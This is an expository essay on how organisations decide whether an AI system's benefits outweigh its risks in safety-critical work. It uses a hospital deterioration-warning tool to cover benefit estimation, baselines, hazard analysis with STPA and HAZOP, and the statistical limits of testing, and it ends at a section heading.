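# Deciding Whether the Benefits of an AI System in Safety-Critical Work Outweigh Its Risks

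## The decision to build, and what a justification must show

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as flying an airliner, running a nuclear reactor or treating a patient. An organisation that wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) in such work has to show beforehand that the system is both safe enough and worth having. The system's justification is the documented case that its expected benefits outweigh its risks, compared with the alternatives. Parts of this practice are much older than machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns its behaviour from data. Aircraft and reactor engineers have long had to argue that their designs are safe, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

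Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that warns staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is deteriorating, which means suddenly worsening in a way that sharply raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. This happens to up to 5 per cent of hospital patients, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, and late transfer to intensive care makes the outcome worse. The tool would calculate a risk score from vital signs in the electronic record and, if the score passed a threshold, alert the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to the bedside.

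Before judging whether the system is a good idea, the hospital has to define its intended use: the task, users and conditions for which it will design and justify the system. The intended use can be narrow. For example, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of DeepCARS, a tool that uses four vital signs to estimate the likelihood of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. DeepCARS comes from the South Korean company VUNO, which employs some of the paper's authors. The trial covers adults on general wards, so good results would not justify using the tool for children or for patients already in intensive care.

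The hospital also needs a baseline, meaning what would happen without the AI system. Most wards already have an early warning score, a points total that nurses can work out from vital signs. Kim and colleagues compare DeepCARS with this ordinary care because the tool would replace it. They also cite a Cochrane review (a systematic survey of the medical evidence) which concluded that conventional scores and response teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths in hospital. A weak baseline leaves room for improvement, but it may also mean that the wards' problem is something other than a lack of good warnings.

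A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. One hazard on the ward is a low score for a patient who is getting worse, which a busy nurse takes as a reason not to check again. Another is a run of false alarms that pulls nurses away from people who need them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, insist that hazards lie in a system's surroundings and not in its mechanism. A wrong score that is harmless on a researcher's laptop is dangerous at a bedside, so nobody can declare the software safe without considering where it will be used.

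Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act uses the same definition, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The hospital can lower the risk with safeguards, such as keeping the nurses' scheduled rounds regardless of the score. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Safeguards also bring hazards. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold to catch more patients, it gets more false alarms.

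### Whether it works, whether it is safe enough, whether it is worth having

Proposals for tools like this tend to treat three separate questions as one, even though a system can pass any two and fail the third. The questions are whether the system performs its task as well as its specification requires, whether it is safe enough, and whether it is worth having, given what else the hospital could do with the same money and nurses.

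CoMET, a display that shows staff how a patient's risk is changing, did its task well but had no proven benefit. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality called it "very accurate" in *Artificial Intelligence Tool Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Patient Deterioration During Pandemic* (2024), based on data from a randomised trial with more than 10,000 patient visits. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues later reported the results for patients in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (2026), which compared beds with and without the display on an 85-bed heart ward. The score clearly reflected something real, since patients whose score spiked stayed in hospital twice as long as the others (6.8 days against 3.4). But the trial found no difference between the groups in time free of emergencies such as cardiac arrest,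 urgent transfer to intensive care or death.

That null result is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The analysis excluded the 11 per cent of patients whom clinicians moved into or out of the display beds, and sicker patients tended to be moved towards the displays. The display also required no particular response from anyone. Still, the null result fits an older pattern. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, includes a 2013 trial with 19,116 patients in which alerts identified patients likely to die or need intensive care, but sending those alerts to the nurse manager did not change the patients' outcomes.

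A tool can also fail to be worth having because something simpler does the job better. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. They measured how well each score ranked patients who would soon die or need intensive care above patients who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI score, got 0.808. NEWS, which a nurse can add up without a computer, got 0.829 and raised fewer false alarms for the same share of cases caught. An AI score called eCART beat them both with 0.895. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, which markets eCART, so people with no stake in eCART need to confirm its lead. AgileMD has less to gain from the finding about NEWS, although Epic is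 a competitor.

A tool can work and save lives overall, yet not be safe enough. Some heart drugs keep the pulse from rising, so a score that relies on heart rate might miss most of the patients who take them. Total deaths could fall while those patients, falsely reassured, did worse than before. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "tolerable risk" to mean the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. A count of lives does not by itself determine that level. Bloomfield and Rushby note one judgment that death caused by a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident that a human driver starts. A fleet of self-driving cars that halved road deaths would fail that standard, whether or not the standard is sensible.

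In the last combination, a system is safe enough and worth having but does not work. This happens when the specification was too ambitious. At the high-risk threshold in the Yale data, the Epic score gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS and eleven for eCART. Earlier research that Edelson and colleagues cite suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. If a small hospital specified four hours' notice and got one, the tool would have failed its specification. But if the hospital had no warning score at night and could not get a better one, an hour might still be well worth having. The hospital should then withdraw the original claim and justify the lesser tool on its own merits.

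### When to ask

The hospital faces these questions at several points. At the proposal stage, it decides whether to spend anything on the idea. During design, it settles the intended use, the threshold and the safeguards. A trial exposes the first patients to the tool, and deployment extends it to everyone. Any major change after that raises the questions again, because with a retrained model or a new records system, the tool is no longer quite what the hospital tested. The National Academies point out that most safety standards already require manufacturers or operators to re-test and re-certify after changes.

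The US Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in an aircraft system's development, while the road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, rather than have investigators examine it after accidents. It also recommends review before and during trials, modeled on the ethics boards that oversee research on people.

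The decision to build matters most at the proposal stage, when saying no wastes only a few meetings. A year later the hospital has signed a contract, its analysts have spent months preparing patient records, and the medical director has promised results to the board. All of this makes stopping more expensive and more embarrassing, even though it isn't evidence that the tool will help patients. The hospital also has fewer alternatives, because it has spent the money that might have paid for another nurse at night.

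There is also an engineering reason. According to the National Academies, errors found late in design cost far more to fix than errors found while the requirements are still on paper. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the system matched its specification. They trace the failures to the earlier task of making sure that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, and sometimes to the steps before it, such as describing the environment or listing the hazards. An organisation settles these things, or neglects to, near the start.

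The start is also when the evidence is thinnest. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, were right to write only that early identification of failing patients "might allow for earlier clinical intervention". CoMET dates from about five years before the pandemic, and its trial, registered in April 2020, reported in February 2026. A hospital that considered the tool when it was new would have waited roughly a decade to learn whether it helped. The DeepCARS trial shows how much effort such evidence can take. To detect a 40 per cent fall in cardiac arrests among patients who cross the alert threshold, Kim and colleagues planned for four hospitals, a year of admissions and some 72,700 patients, and they expect results in 2027.

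When an AI system is proposed, the hospital can look at how similar tools have fared. The record is mixed. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of devices that track patients and raise alerts, includes twelve studies that measured mortality. Five found better survival and seven found no significant change. Among AI warning scores, a randomised trial of a system called CONCERN found a significant fall in deaths, though Kim and colleagues object that the trial ran largely in the environment where the system's developers had built it. Given this record, early approval should be limited. The hospital can pay for the next piece of evidence, record what result would end the project, and leave the decision to deploy open.

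### What AI adds

Much of this would hold for any new piece of hospital equipment. AI makes early evidence harder to rely on, partly because the system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down. Assurance for ordinary software rests largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The National Academies committee adds that a learned model cannot be trusted on cases unlike its training data, and that current methods have trouble detecting such cases. A patient with a rare condition may therefore get an unreliable score that looks like any other patient's.

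Performance also varies between sites. The Epic score reached 0.856 at one Yale campus and 0.727 at another, which had older and sicker patients. Machine learning does not account for all of this drop, since NEWS also fell, from 0.870 to 0.784, and eCART fell by less than either. Some wards are harder to predict. But a learned model can also fail at a new site in ways that a points total does not. Kim and colleagues describe a commercial AI device, cleared for sale in Europe, whose accuracy fell so badly at an independent site that it needed retraining. Results from the developer's own hospital are therefore a poor guide to performance at other hospitals.

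Accuracy tests on old records don't show how people will respond to an AI system. Edelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians were likely to follow an AI system even when it was biased. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Staff can also ignore a tool that gives too many false alarms, or reorganise their work around it, as the clinicians in the CoMET trial did when they moved patients between beds.

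### The five parts of a justification

A justification has five parts: a benefit claim, a risk estimate, a weighing rule, a written argument and a decision. The benefit claim specifies who will be better off, by how much, and against what baseline. For example, "fewer cardiac arrests on general wards than under the present score" is an adequate claim once it includes a number. "Better detection of deterioration" is not enough, because detection is a surrogate measure, a result that stands in for the outcome people care about.

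The risk estimate covers the hazards, the likelihood and severity of the harms, and the residual risk. It is easy to overlook when a tool only gives advice, but such a tool can still cause harm. Kim and colleagues describe DeepCARS as posing minimal risk because it works passively within normal routines. In their trial, however, it replaces the conventional score, so a patient whom that score would have flagged and DeepCARS misses is worse off than before.

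Benefits and risks are measured in different units, so the hospital needs a rule for weighing them, such as how many needless call-outs it will accept to prevent one cardiac arrest. The rule depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. The hospital should set it before the results are in, when nobody knows which rule would favour the project. The written justification, which safety engineers call a safety case in their field, then ties each claim to its evidence so that someone who wasn't involved in the decision can find weaknesses in the argument.

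The final step is the decision, which belongs to a named person or body with the power to refuse. It also needs conditions under which approval would be withdrawn. Kim and colleagues set no predefined criteria for stopping or modifying the use of DeepCARS in their trial because they judged the risk to be minimal. If that judgment is wrong, the plan has no agreed point at which anyone must act.

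## Showing that an AI system would bring a benefit

A hospital has to show that a warning tool brings a benefit before weighing that benefit against the tool's risks. It has to say who gains, by how much and against what baseline, and explain why a cheaper remedy would not do as well. Developers tend to promise other things. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight tools that make predictions about people and found that their developers commonly claimed accuracy, fairness between groups and savings in staff time. A tool could deliver all three without making anyone healthier or safer.

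A patient gains when the tool catches their decline early. The hospital may gain too, if stays get shorter, and the vendor gains from the sale whatever happens to patients. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) would have the hospital ask who benefits and what burdens fall on others. On the ward, false alarms may burden other patients.

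The outcome should be something patients care about for its own sake, such as survival. Most early evidence uses surrogate measures instead, because they are quicker and cheaper to collect. Suppose a tool cut serious harm from 10 patients per 1,000 to 9. A trial would need nearly 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas a few thousand old records are enough to estimate how accurately the tool detects deterioration. A surrogate is useful to the extent that improving it also improves the outcome. Detection accuracy is a distant surrogate, because better detection helps patients only if staff notice the alert, act on it and have a treatment that works.

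### From accuracy to outcome

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 100 deteriorate. The tool raises 260 alerts, of which 60 are true and 200 are false. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is therefore 60 per cent.

But staff had already recognised 40 of those 60 patients, so only 20 of the true alerts are news. Staff act on half of the 20, perhaps because they are busy or have stopped trusting the alerts. Treatment then prevents serious harm in one of the ten patients they reach. Some of the others would have recovered anyway, and some were beyond help. The whole calculation is:

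1,000 patients × 10% who deteriorate × 60% flagged × 1/3 not yet recognised × 1/2 acted on × 1/10 helped = 1 serious harm averted

The hospital can also use the multiplication to compare improvements. If the developer raised sensitivity to 80 per cent and staff already knew about two-thirds of the extra patients, as before, the tool would avert 1.3 harms instead of 1. If staff instead acted on all 20 of the original new alerts, it would avert 2 with no change to the software. The higher sensitivity would avert as many only if staff had missed every extra patient the tool detected. The hospital should therefore ask the developer how well the tool detects deterioration that nobody has yet recognised.

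Preventing one harm per 1,000 patients may be worthwhile, since in a hospital with 20,000 such patients a year it would spare 20 people. This figure also leaves out any benefit from treating the other 40 patients sooner. However, if answering the 200 false alarms led to one serious harm elsewhere on the ward, that would cancel the benefit. The net-benefit formula, one of the rules for weighing benefits against risks, assigns an explicit penalty to those false alarms.

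### What the tool has to beat

The choice of baseline can make the same tool look excellent or marginal. *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) studies German employment offices, whose work is not safety-critical, but the same arithmetic applies. In one of its calculations, an office can give priority to 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers, and 150 of the 1,000 will become long-term unemployed. A model trained on administrative records reaches 42 of those 150, compared with 15 for random selection and 100 for perfect prediction.

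The model does very well compared with random choice, since the office would have to pick 280 people at random to reach the same 42. But caseworkers presumably do better than chance. If they reached 35 using their own judgment, the model would add seven. The calculation also counts every jobseeker the office reaches as a success, whether or not the programme helps them find work.

The realistic alternative to a model is often a simple rule. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls for simple predictors to be a standard benchmark, partly because they cost much less to build and maintain. It describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used detailed survey data to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. Machine learning did about as well as simple benchmarks with a few well-chosen variables. Wang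 and colleagues cite a similar result for COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A linear model with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 available.

Simple rules do not always come so close to matching machine learning. In a study of police misconduct that Liu and colleagues also cite, a bare count had 25 to 30 per cent lower recall than machine learning, meaning that it caught that much less of the misconduct risk. Liu and colleagues call the count competitive. That may be fair for a police department on a small budget, but a quarter is a large loss when each missed case is an injury.

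Adding staff may also bring more benefit for the same resources than improving prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare two uses of caseworkers' time: interviewing each jobseeker over 35 whose work history is missing, which takes an hour and improves the predictions for that group, and opening extra places for jobseekers in general, which takes four hours per place. To match the benefit of the extra places, the interviews would have to cut prediction error in the group by at least 20 per cent. A cut of 17 per cent would already make these jobseekers as predictable as everyone else, so the interviews would have to make them more predictable than average. The extra places therefore look like the safer choice.

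*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) gives a formal framework for such comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that, in this line of research, adding resources usually helps more than better targeting when resources are very scarce, as they are in a hospital with one nurse for a whole ward at night. Another nurse might let staff act on all 20 new alerts in the hypothetical, and would also see patients the tool misses. A checklist that requires staff to examine anyone with a high conventional score would cost less than either the nurse or the tool.

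### Claims that go wrong at the start

Problem formulation is the step where a team turns a real aim into a task for a model, deciding what to predict and what will count as success. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists unmeasurable targets and undefined success criteria among the reasons organisations abandon AI projects.

Some tasks given to AI systems are impossible. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, sorted 283 cases from a public repository of AI incidents by how the technology had failed. They call a task conceptually impossible if there is no plausible link between the data and what the system is meant to predict, such as inferring criminality from a face. A task is practically impossible if the link exists but the data do not. For example, predicting crime would require an accurate record of where and when crimes happen,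 but police records depend on which victims come forward and where officers patrol.

IBM tried to extract treatment timelines from leukaemia records at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, but the doctors' notes were fragmented and mixed up the order of therapies. Software now reads messy text far better, so this obstacle may not be permanent. But better software will not supply missing data about crimes that nobody recorded.

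Raji and colleagues argue that if a product doesn't work, there are no pros and cons to weigh, and it should not be on the market. They are right about this, and policy debates often skip the point. Their cases show how AI fails, but because they come from a list of failures, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

More commonly, the team cannot measure the target, so it predicts a measurable stand-in, or proxy. The best-known example is ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum for choosing patients who should get extra care. Wang and colleagues explain that it was supposed to identify medical need but predicted healthcare costs. People with poor access to care cost less than their health would suggest, so the tool underestimated their need. Liu and colleagues point out that cost is the easiest thing to predict because hospitals collect much of their data for billing, so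 the choice was not simply careless.

A ward tool can have the same problem. If its developer defines deterioration as transfer to intensive care, its predictions will depend on which patients doctors choose to transfer and when beds are free, as well as on how ill patients are. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital had trusted the score and given them less attention, it would have removed the care that made the score correct.

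Even a correct prediction is useless if nobody acts differently because of it. Liu and colleagues mention a large randomised pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions for the best employment programme. They also discuss a US scheme that assigned compulsory services to the people predicted to spend longest on unemployment benefit. The predictions were better than those of earlier models, but predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped.

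Risk and benefit are different quantities. Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without treatment, Y(1) the outcome with it, and X what the hospital knows about the patient. A risk score estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without treatment. The benefit of treatment is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference it makes. A patient close to death from an untreatable cancer may have the highest risk score on the ward and gain nothing from the hospital's response team, while a patient with an early infection and a moderate score could gain a great deal. Ranking patients by risk makes sense when those at higher risk also benefit more from treatment, so a claim of benefit based on such a ranking needs evidence that they do.

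### The dispute over predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan use these problems to argue in general against what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. Besides weak links to action and poor proxies, they object that such systems are used on people unlike those in the training data, that social outcomes are hard to predict, and that accuracy differs between groups. They add that people have no good way to contest a decision and that some will game the score. They called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft, and said in the 2024 journal version that these concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms".

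They want developers to be required to show why a tool is not harmful, and they supply 27 questions for this purpose. They also want organisations to consider responses that need no prediction. For instance, courts can remind defendants of their hearing dates, which reduces missed appearances.

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed the opposing view, that many decisions need only a good forecast. The standard example is carrying an umbrella, which does not affect the rain, so knowing whether it will rain is enough to decide. They applied the idea to hip and knee replacements, which do little for patients who die within the year. Moving the riskiest tenth of operations to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived past the year. Wang and colleagues object that this is nearly four wrong refusals for each right one. This objection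 is weaker than it sounds, because the operations would go to other patients who also need them. Their stronger objection is that the model has no information about who would benefit most from a new joint.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate the benefit to society per dollar of net public cost for prediction tools in four fields. The ratio is infinite in all four, which means that each tool saves the government more than it costs. Better targeting of workplace inspections prevents at least 15,934 serious injuries. An algorithm that chooses which emergency patients to test for a heart attack lets doctors do about a third fewer tests with no overall loss of welfare, provided they also apply a stricter threshold for testing. These gains are possible because people rank cases badly, and software that ranks them better is cheap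 to run repeatedly.

Of the four examples, only the tool for placing college students in courses has had its benefits measured in a randomised trial. The heart-attack calculation does not account for whether doctors would follow the algorithm, a factor that halved the benefit in the ward example. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research and careful trials rather than immediate rollout. They also concede that human judgment is often easy to improve on, and that the gain may be smaller when the alternative is a simple count.

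Field evidence is a better answer to the critics, because it can show that a tool is useful even when it predicts a bad proxy. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which US child-protection teams could consult a risk score for some reported families and not for others. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had the score. The tool predicted placement in foster care within two years, much the same proxy that Wang and colleagues criticise in a related tool from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

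The teams' discussion notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to dig through a family's history and could concentrate on the current allegation. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Workers kept full discretion, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. Nobody could have forecast this benefit from an accuracy test. The trial took place in one county, but it is the kind of evidence that the critics say developers should have to provide.

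### Optimism in the forecast

Until there is a trial, the benefit claim is a forecast, usually by people who want the project to go ahead. Such forecasts can suffer from optimism bias, the tendency to expect lower costs and larger benefits than experience justifies. The best-known measurements of this bias come from transport. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecasts with results for 258 projects and found that costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine cases out of ten, by 28 per cent on average. In 2005 they studied forecasts of demand, which are closer to benefit claims. On 27 rail projects, passenger numbers were on average about half the forecast. Forecasts for 183 road projects were also often wrong, but they were not generally too optimistic, so the bias does not affect every kind of forecast.

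Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread before considering how it differs from them. In 2004 this method raised the estimate for a tram line in Edinburgh from £320 million to £400 million, the budget that would give planners an 80 per cent chance of not overspending. The method works best when forecasting errors are honest mistakes. Flyvbjerg believes that promoters often distort their numbers on purpose to win approval, and such promoters can also choose a reference class that makes their project look better.

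The findings about costs probably apply to AI too. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier found in 2011 that 1,471 information-technology projects had overrun their budgets by 27 per cent on average, and one in six by about 200 per cent. None of this research measured whether a system made patients safer, so applying it to the benefits of AI is an analogy. For the ward tool, a rough reference class is the twelve studies of monitoring devices that measured mortality, five of which found an improvement. A hospital might therefore start by assuming somewhat less than an even chance that a similar tool will measurably reduce deaths, and ask the vendor for reasons to raise that estimate.

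Twelve studies is a small sample, and some of the seven that found no benefit may have missed a modest one. The published evidence is also biased in the other direction, because organisations are less likely to publish evidence on systems that never materialise, as Chappidi and Singh note. AI also changes quickly, so a ten-year-old model's accuracy is a poor guide to a new one's. How often busy nurses act on an alert, and how often treatment then helps, probably change much more slowly. The hospital can therefore test accuracy on its own records and take those two figures from past deployments. If the vendor assumes that staff will act on nine alerts in ten, but staff at comparable hospitals acted on five in ten, the hospital should use the lower figure until a pilot gives it a better one.

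## Estimating the risks of a system that does not yet exist

The hospital has to estimate the ward tool's risks as early as its benefits, when there may be no tool to test. The estimate starts with a list of hazards, because people can't estimate the likelihood of a harm they haven't thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could lead to harm, among the hardest and most failure-prone steps in safety engineering. The analysis requires only a description of what the system will do and where, so it can begin before coding starts.

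### Finding hazards in a concept

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is one of the older methods and originated at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow or pressure. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies the method to the controls of a dam's spillway gates, where the guide words describe faults in sensor readings and commands.

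System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is newer and treats safety as a problem of control. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with conventional software. Its leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal, but the software took the signals for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

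*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the method into four steps, all of which the hospital could carry out on paper for its ward tool. The first step is to name the losses and hazards. Here the loss is a death or serious harm that timely care would have prevented, and the main hazard is that a deteriorating patient goes without a bedside review. The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. A nurse measures vital signs and enters them in the record, the tool reads the record and alerts the response team, the team treats the patient, and the next set of vital signs shows the effect.

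The hospital then takes each control action in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard categories for this. For the action "alert the response team", the analysis might look like this:

| How the alert could be unsafe | Example on the ward | Possible safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | A heart drug keeps a failing patient's pulse down, so the score stays under the threshold | Nurses can call the team whatever the score |
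| Present when it causes harm | The team leaves a sick patient to see a stable one | A nurse confirms the alert before the team leaves another patient |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A nurse enters the 2 a.m. readings at 5 a.m., so the alert comes three hours late | The tool gives no score once the readings are too old |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Oxygen briefly improves the readings and the alert clears before anyone comes | The alert stays on until a clinician records a review |

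In the last step, the hospital looks for the reasons behind each entry. If nurses enter readings late because the whole ward shares one computer, a second computer would improve safety more than a better model would. The hospital also needs to check whether the requirements create new hazards. An alert that stays on until someone records a review could tempt a busy nurse to record one that never took place. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem with an aircraft's fire-suppression system, which brings hazards of its own, and they recommend that engineers repeat the analysis until the list stops changing.

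Almost everything in the table would also apply to a score that nurses add up by hand. Hazards that come from machine learning are easier to miss. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems and found that most covered only the system in operation. Just two also modelled its development, even though the root cause of a failure may lie in the training data or process. The hospital's diagram starts with a nurse taking readings, so someone working through it would probably not ask whether the developer had used transfers to intensive care as a proxy for deterioration.

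Qi and colleagues propose extending the diagram to cover data collection, training and the layers inside the model. The hospital can start analysing data collection at the proposal stage by asking where the training records came from and who decided what counted as deterioration. It can't analyse the layers until there is a model. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) makes similar additions to HAZOP. Even an extended analysis has trouble with a guide word like "wrong", because a team can record that a learned model's score may be wrong but often can't say for which patients.

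Many developers of machine-learning products do no hazard analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, attribute this to the time it takes and the need for experienced safety engineers, and suggest that language models could do part of the work under human supervision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends collections of past incidents as another source of ideas, since its own detailed lists of hazards are not exhaustive. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they mention, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. Leveson developed STPA, so that claim needs independent support. Even if it is correct, STPA could find more hazards than an older method such as HAZOP and still miss some.

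### The numbers available early

Once the hospital has a list of hazards, it needs a rough idea of how likely each one is to cause harm. Records of comparable systems are most useful when they give the amount of use as well as the number of harms. In 2013, for example, the US had 32,719 road deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Lists of AI incidents don't include how much the systems were used, so they can't provide a similar rate.

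A predicted failure rate is weaker evidence than an operating record. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Batteries are also far better understood than learned models.

Simulation lets engineers create dangerous situations without endangering anyone. They can send a virtual child into a virtual road in fog a thousand times and vary the speed each time. However, small omissions from the simulation can make its failure rate differ from the real one. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, even though the real aircraft used the same pedals. The software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they would have in the aircraft.

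Tests on historical data are the cheapest way to estimate how many cases a tool misses and how many false alarms it gives. If the tool flags 60 of 100 past cases of deterioration, the hospital can be fairly confident that it would flag between 50 and 70 per cent of cases among similar patients. But old records can make a tool look better than it is. If a reading is recorded as taken at 2 a.m. but the nurse entered it at 5 a.m., the test will count a warning that the tool could not have given at the time.

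A shadow trial would expose this problem. The tool runs on live data, but staff don't see its output, so it cannot affect care. The hospital learns how often data arrive late or not at all and how many alerts a night shift would get, but not what staff would do with those alerts. Some results are also hard to interpret. If the tool flags a patient whom nurses have already started treating, and the patient recovers, the alert may look false even though it was correct.

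Developers of self-driving cars do something similar, though the car does drive itself. A trained driver takes over when a failure seems imminent, and engineers later work out whether the car would have crashed, which requires assumptions about what other road users would have done.

### Why testing cannot show that a harm is very rare

All of these methods work better for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose that each trial of a system has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

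(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a run without failures would be less than 5 per cent.

If a test includes 30 deteriorating patients who take heart-slowing drugs and the ward tool catches all of them, it could still be missing one such patient in ten. To show that the tool seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need to see no such harm in 30,000 patients, which is a year and a half of admissions at 20,000 a year. The hospital would also have to recognise the harm. Patients on general wards die for many reasons, and it may be impossible to tell which of them a correct score would have saved.

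A death on the road is easier to count. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula is the one above, rearranged for any confidence level C and any reliability R, where R is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure:

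n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles makes R equal to 1 − 0.0000000109. With C at 95 per cent, the calculation is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the same rule, that record was consistent with a rate of up to 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The record was therefore very little evidence of whether the cars' death rate was high or low.

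The figure of 275 million miles is also the most favourable case, because a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million. To estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Even at 50 per cent confidence, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, the failure-free distance is 64 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system at least matches the human rate.

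These calculations assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test, a point Lorenzo Strigini makes in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A developer who retrains the model halfway through, or moves the cars to a snowier city, can't simply add the miles driven before the change to those driven after it. The developer may have good reasons to think the change makes little difference, but those reasons then become part of the evidence and need checking.

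Testing before deployment therefore cannot, by itself, show that a risk is very low. The problem is worse in aviation, where a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require three billion failure-free hours. Driverless fleets now have much longer records than Google had in 2015, but they built up those records largely after deployment, by carrying passengers.

Part of the remaining evidence has to come from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think that black-box testing of learned components gives very low confidence, and they recommend adding a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly, or a second system that works differently. The hospital could keep its conventional score running beside the AI score and respond to an alert from either. If each score missed one deteriorating patient in ten, and their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss one in a hundred.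 But both scores use heart rate, so a drug that affects heart rate could make both miss the same patient. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming independence for this reason. The backup probably makes patients safer, but it is hard to calculate by how much.

### Risks that arise through users

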